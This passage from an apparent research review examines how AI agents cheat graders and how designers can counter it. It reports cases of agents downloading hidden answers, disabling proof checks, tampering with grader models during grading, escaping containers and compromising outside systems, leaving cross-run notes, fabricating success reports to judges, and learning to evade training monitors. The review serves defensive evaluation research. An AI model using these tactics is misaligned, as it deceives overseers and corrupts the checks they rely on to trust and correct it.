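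The figures for separation probably overstate how much cheating it would stop. Zheng and colleagues judged which past attacks would have failed, but didn't rerun the agents to see what they would try instead. In the Terminal-Bench study, attackers could adapt. When they knew only the task, separation reduced their success by 54% for GPT-5.6-Sol, 57% for Claude Opus 5 and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### How the remaining cheating works

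It is hard for a grader to detect that an agent used leaked answers, because the submitted work may be correct. In one task from BenchShield, the agent had to work out which telecom billing records belonged to the same customer. It found the benchmark's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. The result passed all ten tests. Another agent earned the same reward by analysing the records as intended.

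The 12 SplitBench passes in this category came from answers that the attacker remembered or found online. Houlamy and colleagues treat such passes as outside the framework's scope, but in training they would still reward an agent for work it hadn't done. Blocking the network would prevent a download but not recall from memory. Unpublished test inputs address both, if the agent can't reach them another way. In some BenchShield tasks, the agent could reach protected information through a mailbox or chat database that it had to use for its work.

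Other cheating is contained in the submitted work itself, which the grader has to receive. In BenchShield's second main example, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The agent's submitted file included a setting that turned off the check that would have rejected an invalid proof. The separate grader rebuilt the project from scratch, but it applied the setting and gave full reward.

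The work an agent submits can also interfere with grading after the agent has stopped. One agent had to write a program that planned movements for a two-legged robot. When the grader ran the program, the program changed the grader's model of the robot so that the robot had almost no weight, which made nearly any movement acceptable. A record of the agent's own actions would show no forbidden change, because the change happened during grading.

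SplitBench blocks false reports that the requested feature works, but its three faked implementations also passed because the cheating was inside the submitted code. In one task, the agent had to add certain statistics to a software library. Its code instead passed the test inputs to another library that already calculated those statistics. The trusted grader received the right values and could not check how the code had produced them. The original graders rejected all three submissions, but only because the attacker had tailored them to SplitBench.

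Limiting which files reach the grader reduces this kind of cheating. Claude Opus 5's success with the grader's code ended at 63.1% when Zeng and colleagues let their repair loop change the list of files, and at 86.6% when they didn't. But the list has to include the deliverable, and the agent may put the interference there.

Weak criteria accounted for 47 of the 64 passes against SplitBench. In one task, the agent had to count the tokens (units of text) in a dataset and write the total to a file. The test checked only whether the right number appeared somewhere in the file, so a file containing every number below ten million passed. The original graders also accepted 40 of these 47 submissions. SplitBench deliberately keeps a benchmark's tests unchanged, whereas the repair loop strengthens them but still grades submissions in the environment that runs their code. A designer could combine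 the two approaches, since they address different weaknesses.

A grader can also count its own failure as the agent's success, as the original grader of one DeepSWE task did when it counted crashed tests as passes. Agents can cause such errors deliberately. In 21 links of the cheating chains recorded in BenchShield's collection, control over something that belonged to the grader led to an error that counted as a pass. A clean environment doesn't change a rule that counts a crash as a pass, so the designer has to require a complete set of valid results, as SplitBench does.

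Finally, an agent may get past the isolation itself. In one BenchShield case, the agent couldn't write to the protected folder that held the graded output. It discovered that the service managing its container accepted requests from inside the container without a password, and used the service to put its answer in the folder. The grader rejected the answer for another reason, so the agent earned nothing. The service was part of the evaluation system and didn't appear in any of the task's files, so the task's author couldn't have found the weakness by checking them.

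According to Houlamy and colleagues, the agents that escaped their container in OpenAI's tests in July 2026 also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for material related to their tasks. Agents had earlier used shared credentials on a package server to leave notes for other runs. Such notes could carry answers from one episode to another even if each grader were secure. The SplitBench campaign provides no evidence about how often attackers could do this, because its instructions prohibited escapes.

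### Would an ordinary agent do this?

An attacker told to cheat shows which weaknesses exist, but not how often an agent with an ordinary task would use them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving 13 models from 2024 and 2025 realistic tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring. In the original version, the agent could access grading scripts and other revealing files, as it can in many public benchmarks.

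The models attempted to cheat in 6.5% of cases on average, with individual rates from 0% to 13.9%. Thaman then tried four protective measures, separately and together:

| Protection | Attempts with cheating | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | – |
| Changing file names or adding unpredictable codes to intermediate results | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Checking that the agent carried out each step | 4.4% | 32.3% |
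| Removing revealing files from the agent's reach | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Protecting the grader and its files, and applying strict format rules | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

Task success hardly changed, at 83.2% without the protections and 82.8% with all four. Together, the protections left slightly less cheating than the roughly 1.3% that would have remained if each had independently removed its own share.

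The percentages count cheating that appeared in the logs, whether or not it earned a reward. An agent that read a revealing file counted as cheating even if its work was correct, and once the file was removed, no agent could be counted for reading it. The remaining 0.8% is therefore not the share of rewards that went to cheating agents. It may also be too low because the automatic rules could miss unfamiliar methods, although a manual review of 50 unflagged attempts found no cheating.

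Ordinary agents cheated more when the work was harder. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, raising the typical number of commands in an honest solution from 12 to 23, without adding opportunities to cheat. The cheating rate rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's increase alone could be chance, but an increase in every model is unlikely to be. BenchShield's collection is consistent with this, since the typical first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through a run, after the agent had done some legitimate work.

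The repair study may miss the situation in which an ordinary agent is most likely to cheat, which is when it can't solve the task. The study kept only tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna could solve, and the stronger models did most of them honestly, so an ordinary agent would have had little reason to look for weaknesses in those graders. The repair method also doesn't work on tasks the agent can't solve, because the loop needs a model that can solve the task to check each repair.

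For an agent that is trying to do its work, the results for attackers that knew only the task are probably closer to the real risk than the results for attackers that had the grading code. After repair, the attackers without the code still succeeded in 8% to 12% of their attempts on Terminal-Bench, but an ordinary agent would seldom make such an attempt. An agent that can't see the code during an episode may still know it, because the graders for many public benchmarks are online and the model may have learned about them before its first attempt.

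## Can the submitted work influence the judge who reads it?

Submitted work can influence its judge because the work is a message to that judge. Many tasks, such as writing a legal memo, have no program that can check the answer, so a person or a language model has to read it. Engineers can put this judge on a machine that the agent never touches, but the judge still has to read the work, and reading it changes what the judge believes.

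Some of this influence is intended, because the grade should depend on the work. Suppose the agent that repaired the leap-year program also submits a report on what went wrong. The report can help the judge by identifying the line that mishandled 1900. It can also mislead the judge about the quality of the work, perhaps by describing tests that the agent never ran, or contain text meant to pass for instructions from the people who set up the grading. A false claim resembles input tampering, and a fake instruction resembles reward-function tampering, but both are part of the deliverable, which even a separate grader has to read.

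### Human raters who approved wrong answers

The best-known evidence on human judges comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a program trained to imitate people's ratings usually supplies the reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, and the reward depended on the two easiest tests, which stood in for a hurried human check. People then judged the models' work without knowing whether it was produced before or after training. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

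| Task and source of reward | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models' answers barely became more correct. On the questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, all of which wrong programs often passed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models' wrong work misled people far less often.

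These figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The program that computed the reward was not given the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

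Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the question-answering experiments with a newer model and gave the full story to both the model and the reward program. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the new model but without the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, though the code had also cut short about a third of that model's problem descriptions. Their result suggests that training creates less incentive for persuasion when the model can find the right answer and the judge can check it. But because they restored the story to both at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

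In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see product details hidden from the customer. One assistant was trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation, and it learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The other was trained on ratings given after a simulation had shown the rater what the customer bought and whether it met their needs. A language model played both customer and rater during training, and the researchers then tested the assistants with people.

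| Measure in the human study | Rated at once | Rated after the simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the facts (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customers who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Ratings at the end of the conversation did not distinguish the honest assistant from the misleading one. The simulated outcome helped because the assistant could influence which television the customer bought but not whether it had the right screen. In the loan experiment on MONA, by contrast, approval based on outcomes brought hacking back because the loan summary could influence the decision that determined its own score. Judging by outcomes therefore works best when the outcome depends on facts the agent cannot alter.

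### What model judges overlook

A model judge can work faster than a person, but it may give too much weight to how the agent describes its work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined runs in which an agent failed at a customer-service task but presented it as done, and measured how well five models could distinguish them from real successes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no combination of model and instructions scored above 0.65, even when the judge received the full specification of the correct result.

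When the same judges compared two failed runs, one that admitted the failure and one that claimed success, they rated the honest run as more likely to have failed about 70% to 82% of the time, which is worse than chance. Neither run deserved more reward than the other. A policy trained on such scores would learn to stop admitting failure.

Judges also miss faults when they don't see the evidence. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Some of the faults left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the original correct runs just as often because it was reading the same text. When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it caught all of these faults and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs.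 Real work is messier than this scripted support desk, but the comparison shows that a judge's accuracy can depend heavily on what it examines.

Better agents may also produce more convincing failures. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, asked three model judges to assess code repairs from 35 public entries to SWE-bench Verified. The judges were more likely to accept a failed repair if it came from a more capable agent, even after Li controlled for task difficulty. A follow-up with eight versions of another coding agent found the same pattern. One possible reason is that the reference tests sometimes reject correct repairs, and stronger agents may produce more of these. Human reviewers have not yet checked the repairs to settle this.

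A judge's measured accuracy may not carry over to the next version of an agent. When Li corrected the judges' scores for a new version using error rates measured on the old one, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Training continually produces new versions of a policy, so checking the judge once at the start is not enough.

### A grader that runs the work

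*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model grader that combines several defences. The benchmark has 60 software tasks, which senior engineers wrote as deliberately vague requests. Sometimes the best response is a warning or a question with no code, which tests alone can't grade. GPT-6 Sol instead grades each attempt against criteria that the agent never sees.

The grader reads the record of the attempt, inspects the code and runs it. In 44 tasks, automatic checks run first, but their results serve only as evidence. The grader also verifies the agent's final report. In 48 tasks, an attempt must meet at least one criterion about truthful reporting to pass. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 had to make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy. It repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it failed because its report opened by saying the labels were fixed when known problems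 remained.

To keep the grader from mistaking submitted text for instructions, the system also uses tags to separate the submitted material from the grader's instructions, and the grader ignores any instruction files the agent leaves in the workspace. Because grading takes place in the agent's own container, the system stops leftover processes, checks that nobody has modified the grader program, and takes the verdict directly from the grader's output. It adds the grading criteria to the container only after the agent has finished.

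Heiner and colleagues don't report how often agents tried to pass text off as instructions, or how often the tags failed. Their grader still has to read the tagged text and interpret it correctly. SplitBench's trusted grader is less open to influence because it only compares values, and no wording in a submission can make it treat two different values as equal.

The published reliability check covers 293 verdicts on five tasks. Three models considered as graders each agreed with an engineer on 85–86% of the verdicts, and a second engineer agreed with the first on 85%. When choosing the better of two attempts, the models matched the first engineer on 9 to 14 of 15 pairs, and the second engineer did so on 14. GPT-6 Sol was not one of the three models, though Heiner and colleagues judged it comparable in an internal test. The engineers saw the models' verdict whenever all three agreed, which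 may have raised the agreement. The study measured accuracy on ordinary attempts, so it doesn't show how well the grader resists an agent trained to persuade it.

### The price of a more careful judge

Running the work takes more computation than reading about it and requires protection from the submitted code. It helps only if the judge runs the right checks. The evaluators in the 2024 programming study could run the programs, but their own tests were often too weak to expose the errors. The equivalent for a written report is looking up its sources, which can take longer than reading it.

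Withholding the agent's own commentary takes almost no effort, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, substantially biased judges towards success. Li, however, randomly showed or hid the agent's final message and found that showing it did not increase wrongly accepted repairs. Hiding the closing message did not make the customer-service judges reliable either. Commentary may also reveal a limitation that the judge would otherwise miss, and a judge who never sees the agent's report cannot penalise false statements in it.

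Fixed criteria give a judge less room to reward a confident tone, but someone has to write them. Senior engineers wrote 1,287 criteria for the 60 tasks in *sudo L7*, and another engineer reviewed each task. Criteria can have gaps, just as tests can, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) raises the concern that their wording may suggest a verdict regardless of the answer.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore measures the correlation between judges' errors separately from their accuracy. The following calculation is the author's own. Suppose each judge accepts 20% of bad work and 90% of good work.

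| Rule | Bad work accepted | Good work accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 90% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| All three must accept, independent errors | 0.8% | 72.9% |
| Three judges that always make the same errors | 20% | 90% |

Persuasive work could push the judges towards the last row. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, models from three companies all gave higher scores to runs that used success-related wording, regardless of the result. Using three such judges would triple the cost, and they might still accept the same false claims.

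A designer can also have people or reliable tests check a random sample of the judge's verdicts, as *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends. The sample has to come from the current agent, so the checking has to continue for as long as the agent keeps changing. The judge's scores may not reduce the amount of checking much. In Li's comparison of agent versions, adding a judge's scores to 80 tasks with known results narrowed the margin of error by only 5%.

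### Sealing the operator in with the agent

Using a separate grader keeps the judge away from the agent. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes the opposite arrangement, in which the judge stays with the agent and both are cut off from everyone else. This is meant to prevent a very capable agent from seeking power in the outside world to control its own reward.

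The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends first, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. The agent chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It might persuade the operator to do something outside, but that cannot increase the current episode's reward, which is fixed before the door opens.

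This argument assumes that the agent understands its situation correctly. The agent might suppose that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory eventually holds, and that someone could change that number after the operator leaves. Past experience would not rule this out if nobody had ever altered the memory. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. If a model uses ℓ units of memory, its initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model that tracks events outside the room should need more memory than one that treats the outside world as frozen, so a small β favours the frozen version. They prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles on a harmless model approaches 1. The proof assumes that harmful models need more memory, and the algorithm would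 take far too much computation to run.

The room doesn't protect the operator's judgement. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to give a convincing answer, and that the answer will be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise a correct one. They consider this tolerable because people can discover a mistake later and try again. In the next episode, for example, operators could ask for the best argument against a new proposal before deciding whether to trust it. But this works only if the operators haven't already acted on a bad answer in a way they can't undo.

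The agent could also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That reply assumes the operator knows which later actions would serve the agent. The sealed room also makes persuasion harder to resist in one respect, because the operator can't consult a colleague outside or look something up before giving the reward.

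### Does decoupled approval protect the judge?

Decoupled approval protects the judge's feedback from persuasion only when the persuasion doesn't favour the action in the query. The method cancels an influence that raises every score equally, but written work often contains arguments for rating that particular work highly.

Suppose the agent can write a plain, correct report worth 1 point or a persuasive, wrong report worth 0. It chooses the persuasive one with probability q, and persuasion can add 2 points to a score. These figures are again the author's own. The agent draws two reports independently, submits one and asks the judge to score the other.

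| Effect of the persuasive report | Average score, plain report | Average score, persuasive report | Gap in favour of the plain report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting it makes the judge more generous to everything | 1 + 2q | 2q | 1 |
| Submitting it makes the judge favour other persuasive reports | 1 | 2q | 1 − 2q |
| Reading it in the query makes the judge overrate it | 1 | 2 | −1 |

A submitted report that makes the judge favor persuasive reports is what Uesato and colleagues call a self-aggrandizing action, so decoupling helps only while such reports are rare. In the last row, the persuasion is in the query itself, so training pushes the policy towards the persuasive report from the start, whatever the agent submitted and however rarely it uses persuasion.

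The judge could score a short description of each report instead of the report itself. This would leave less room for persuasion, but the judge would have to predict the quality of work they hadn't read. A description such as "explain the leap-year fault and list the tests I ran" could lead to either an honest report or a false one.

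## Do these protections last when a model is trained against them?

Training can weaken a protection that would work in a single episode. Most evidence on graders comes from finished models that attack a grader only a few times, whereas a policy in training may face the same grader thousands of times. Every reward gives the policy some information about the grader, even if the agent can't affect the grader in any episode. Developers report finding new ways of cheating throughout their training runs. In the most direct comparison, removing a loophole worked better than penalising the model for using it.

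### What the reward gives away

Suppose a task has a hidden numerical answer, equally likely to be any of 1,000 values, and the grader uses the same answer in every episode. An agent that can't do the task can only guess, but a learner that never repeated a wrong guess would find the answer after about 500 pass-or-fail attempts on average. If training updates the policy after every 64 attempts, this takes about eight updates. The policy then contains the answer, although no agent saw it or touched the grader. The calculations in this example are the author's own.

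Real training is less systematic. When every attempt in a group fails, the common methods that compare attempts provide no learning signal, so the policy keeps guessing until a guess is right. With 1,000 possible answers, random guessing would find the right one at least once in 512 attempts about 40% of the time. A run may also make fewer than 512 attempts at each task. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model on 992 programming problems and sampled about 100 attempts at each. With that many attempts, random guessing would have a 10% chance of finding one answer among 1,000, but it would find a yes-or-no answer almost immediately.

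A reward that gives partial credit reveals the answer much faster than an all-or-nothing reward. Suppose the answer is a three-digit code and the reward is the share of digits in the right place. Trying 000, 111 and so on up to 999 reveals which digits the code contains. Those 10 attempts leave at most six possible orders, so 16 attempts are always enough.

Fresh random inputs for each attempt remove this leak, because the answer from one attempt is no use in the next. Fixed hidden tests still leak, however well engineers hide them during the episode, and so does a secret seed that stays the same between attempts.

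Small changes to old tests may not stop an agent from using stored answers. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training teams of agents in 147 environments. One task was to write a compiler, which the grader checked on public test programs with only the names and spacing changed. One agent stored the expected outputs in a table that ignored such differences. The table matched all 518 altered programs, and the agent scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. Deeper alterations made the table miss 98.6% of the time, but the researchers regard newly generated programs as the only complete fix.

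Even fresh tests can reveal which answers are common. In a graphics-driver task, 93% of the visible cases of one type were supposed to fail. The three best submissions scored between 0.71 and 0.76, while the best honest driver scored 0.37. About 80% of each top score came from always reporting failure.

A better scoring rule can take away this advantage. Let t be the share of valid cases a program accepts and u the share of invalid cases it rejects. Multiplying t by u gives nothing to a program that always returns the same verdict, but a coin flip still earns ½ × ½ = ¼. The rule

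t + u − 1

gives both of them 0 on average and a perfect program 1. Zarov and colleagues adopted this rule for some tasks and recommend checking that trivial strategies score about zero.

### How one false pass spreads

Training also amplifies whatever happens to pass. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes a typical rule for software-repair tasks. *One to More, More to One* compares G attempts at the same task, and if k of them pass, each pass gets the weight

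(G − k) / (G − 1).

With eight attempts, a pass gets a weight of 1 if it is the only one and 4/7 if it is one of four. The rule therefore reinforces a success most strongly when the task is hard. It gives honest and false successes the same weight, and in Thaman's experiments, agents cheated more on harder tasks.

The same method later trains the model on its own recorded successes, with more examples from tasks it rarely solves. This would reinforce any false passes among them again.

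Fabrication can increase quickly during training. In an early trial reported in *CoHARL* (2026), the reward combined test results with a judge's verdict, and the rate at which the agent fabricated task completion rose from 31% to 78% within ten training steps.

### What developers find during training

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), by Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, describes in detail how two large models cheated during training. In software-repair tasks, agents repeatedly looked up the published fix. Some installed a newer release of the project and read its code. Others downloaded the current source or read the public discussion that had led to the repair. These methods don't interfere with the grader, but the resulting repairs pass even a separate grader's hidden tests.

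The team responded in four stages:

1. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples in which it recognised such reasoning as a mistake and returned to the task.
2. They removed later versions from each project's history, along with build logs, caches and compiled files that could reveal the fix. They also restricted network access.
3. A dedicated "hack agent" searched the cleaned environments for remaining leaks. It found many that the team had not seen in training, and the team repeated the cleaning until it found no more.
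4. During training, the team audited records of the agents' work. A model grader also looked for cheating in many of the coding tasks, and any confirmed case received a reward of zero.

Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training for both models, or fewer than about 500 of the roughly 25,000 attempts in each step. This figure excludes undetected cheating. Grading, which also ranked honest solutions by quality, took 12.7% of the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for the larger model.

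The hack agent, like the repair loop that Zeng and colleagues tested, can show only that one attacker can no longer find an exploit. Zarov and colleagues later found that 519 of 2,698 tasks in a MiMo coding environment still contained the solution, though the hack agent may not have screened those copies of the tasks.

The researchers' own training run needed 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. They checked between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days. The most common fault, found in 60 environments, was feedback that revealed some form of the reference answer. One public collection listed every hidden test by name after a failed attempt.

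When one way of cheating was blocked, agents often switched to another. After the researchers removed later repairs from the project histories in one collection, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the code or the repair from the internet instead. Those sessions had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others, so training would have strongly favoured downloading.

A protection may also fail without anyone noticing. One task required a database server written in Rust, but an agent submitted a small Rust program that started a server written in Python. An isolation program should have prevented this, but it had never worked in that environment, and the grader had been running submissions without it.

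Isolation alone would not have been enough, because a submission can contain forbidden code or a table of answers. Zarov and colleagues therefore check the source and the build before running the program. These checks can also reject honest work, and the resulting zero reward affects the policy just as a deserved zero would.

Other developers describe similar measures. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that agents found reference code through project history, downloads and installed packages. Its developers hid the history and allowed connections only to approved services. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) bases its blocking rules on cheating its developers had already observed, and excludes confirmed cases from training.

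The software around the agent can also create a new leak. *CoHARL* lets a second program propose changes to the code that supplies the agent's tools and context. In a separate search without training, an automatic check rejected all six proposals because they tried to restore access to hidden tests. An inspection of the code of the five versions accepted in the main run found no such access, though it can't rule out other routes.

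Some loopholes will probably survive until training, so *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict when cheating will take over, defined as the first training step at which at least half of sampled attempts involve cheating. Developers can use this prediction to choose a safer order of tasks or identify the prompts that contribute most to cheating. In later training runs, these changes delayed the point at which cheating took over.

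### Penalising tampering or preventing it

Wong and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. Their programming environment had a loophole that let a response replace the function that ran the tests. They trained Qwen3-4B with the loophole open, with it open but its use penalised, and with it removed, doing ten runs per condition.

With the loophole open and no penalty, cheating became dominant in all ten runs. Most of the penalised runs also ended in cheating. The penalties came from a monitor, either a judge model that read the response or a probe, a small classifier that read the model's internal activity. When tested with the loophole removed, the model trained with the standard judge solved 12.7% of problems, slightly more than before training but far fewer than the model trained without the loophole. The model trained with the probe solved slightly fewer than before training.

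The model learned the monitor's weaknesses from the penalties, without access to the monitor itself. The share of cheating responses that included an explanation after the code was 5% without a monitor and 29% with the judge, and the judge was more likely to miss cheating in those responses. In the first three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30% to 34% on the same responses, so a judge held in reserve would have had many of the same weaknesses.

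As with the 2020 tampering detector, a monitor's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it held up when a model was trained against it. The researchers also simulated monitors by reversing some of the correct labels at random. Simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate did at least as well as real ones of similar or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for the model to learn.

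The rewards in this experiment show why evasion matters so much. The following extension of the researchers' calculation is the author's own. A response earns 0.5 if its code compiles and another 3 if it passes, and it loses 3 if the monitor flags it. Suppose the monitor catches a share a of cheating and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, and the model can solve the problem with probability p. The average rewards are then

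cheating: 3.5 − 3a

honest work: 0.2 + 3p.

Cheating earns more reward than honest work whenever a, the share of cheating the monitor catches, is less than 1.1 − p, where p is the share of problems the model solves. If the model solves 35% of problems and the monitor catches 90% of cheating, honest work earns 1.25 and cheating earns 0.8. If evasion reduces the share caught to less than 75%, cheating earns more. On problems the model solves less than 10% of the time, cheating earns more even if the monitor catches every case, because the monitor also penalises some honest failures.

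With the loophole removed, a false solution earns at most 0.5, and an honest attempt whose code compiles earns 0.5 + 3p on average. The honest attempt therefore earns at least as much for any p, so designers don't have to balance the size of the penalty against the monitor's errors.

The researchers could remove the loophole because they already knew about it, whereas a monitor might catch something unexpected. The result also comes from one small model that answered without written reasoning. Wong and colleagues conclude that better monitoring can help but doesn't replace designing the environment carefully. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which studies how to suppress cheating by changing a model's internal activity, also acknowledges that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler.

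Xiaomi gives zero reward for confirmed cheating, so its penalty also depends on detection. The low rate it reports could mean that the models seldom cheated, that they learned to avoid detection, or some of both.

Removing examples of cheating from earlier training data can help too. In *Countdown-Code*, researchers removed every such example from the data that prepared a model for reinforcement learning. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even though the model could still have used the loophole. This method also depends on someone recognising the cheating in the data.

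### Leaky and strict graders

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used a leaky grader and a strict one on the same programming tasks. The leaky grader ran the tests together with the submitted files, so a submission could end the tests early, return an object that counted as equal to anything, or change the reported results. The strict grader blocked all three methods by running the solution in a separate process and comparing the returned values as text.

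All the reinforcement learning used the leaky grader, and the strict grader only checked the results. In one setting, the instructions described the three methods, and all four models' pass rates on the leaky grader rose during training while their strict pass rates stayed near zero. Telling the models not to cheat delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. In the other setting, the models had learned about the test software from earlier training documents, and all four again learned to cheat.

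This experiment shows how much reward the strict grader would have withheld, but not what a model would have learned from training against it. Some submissions that passed the strict grader simply contained the expected answers. Training would have rewarded those submissions, and might have made them more common once the other methods stopped working.

Zhang's comparison trained separate models with weaker and stronger tests, but it measured wrong answers that passed the tests, not tampering. The share of these answers didn't grow even in a run twice as long, and in two other model families it stayed flat or fell. By contrast, tampering took over every unpenalised run in the main experiment by Wong and colleagues. The difference may arise because replacing the test function works on every problem, so each success reinforces the same behaviour. A gap in one problem's tests usually rewards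 a mistake that doesn't help on other problems.

None of these studies compares decoupled approval, counterfactual reward, hidden tests and separate graders in a single training run, and perhaps no study does. The closest is still the 2020 REALab experiment, which compared decoupled approval with a reward channel the agent could not corrupt.
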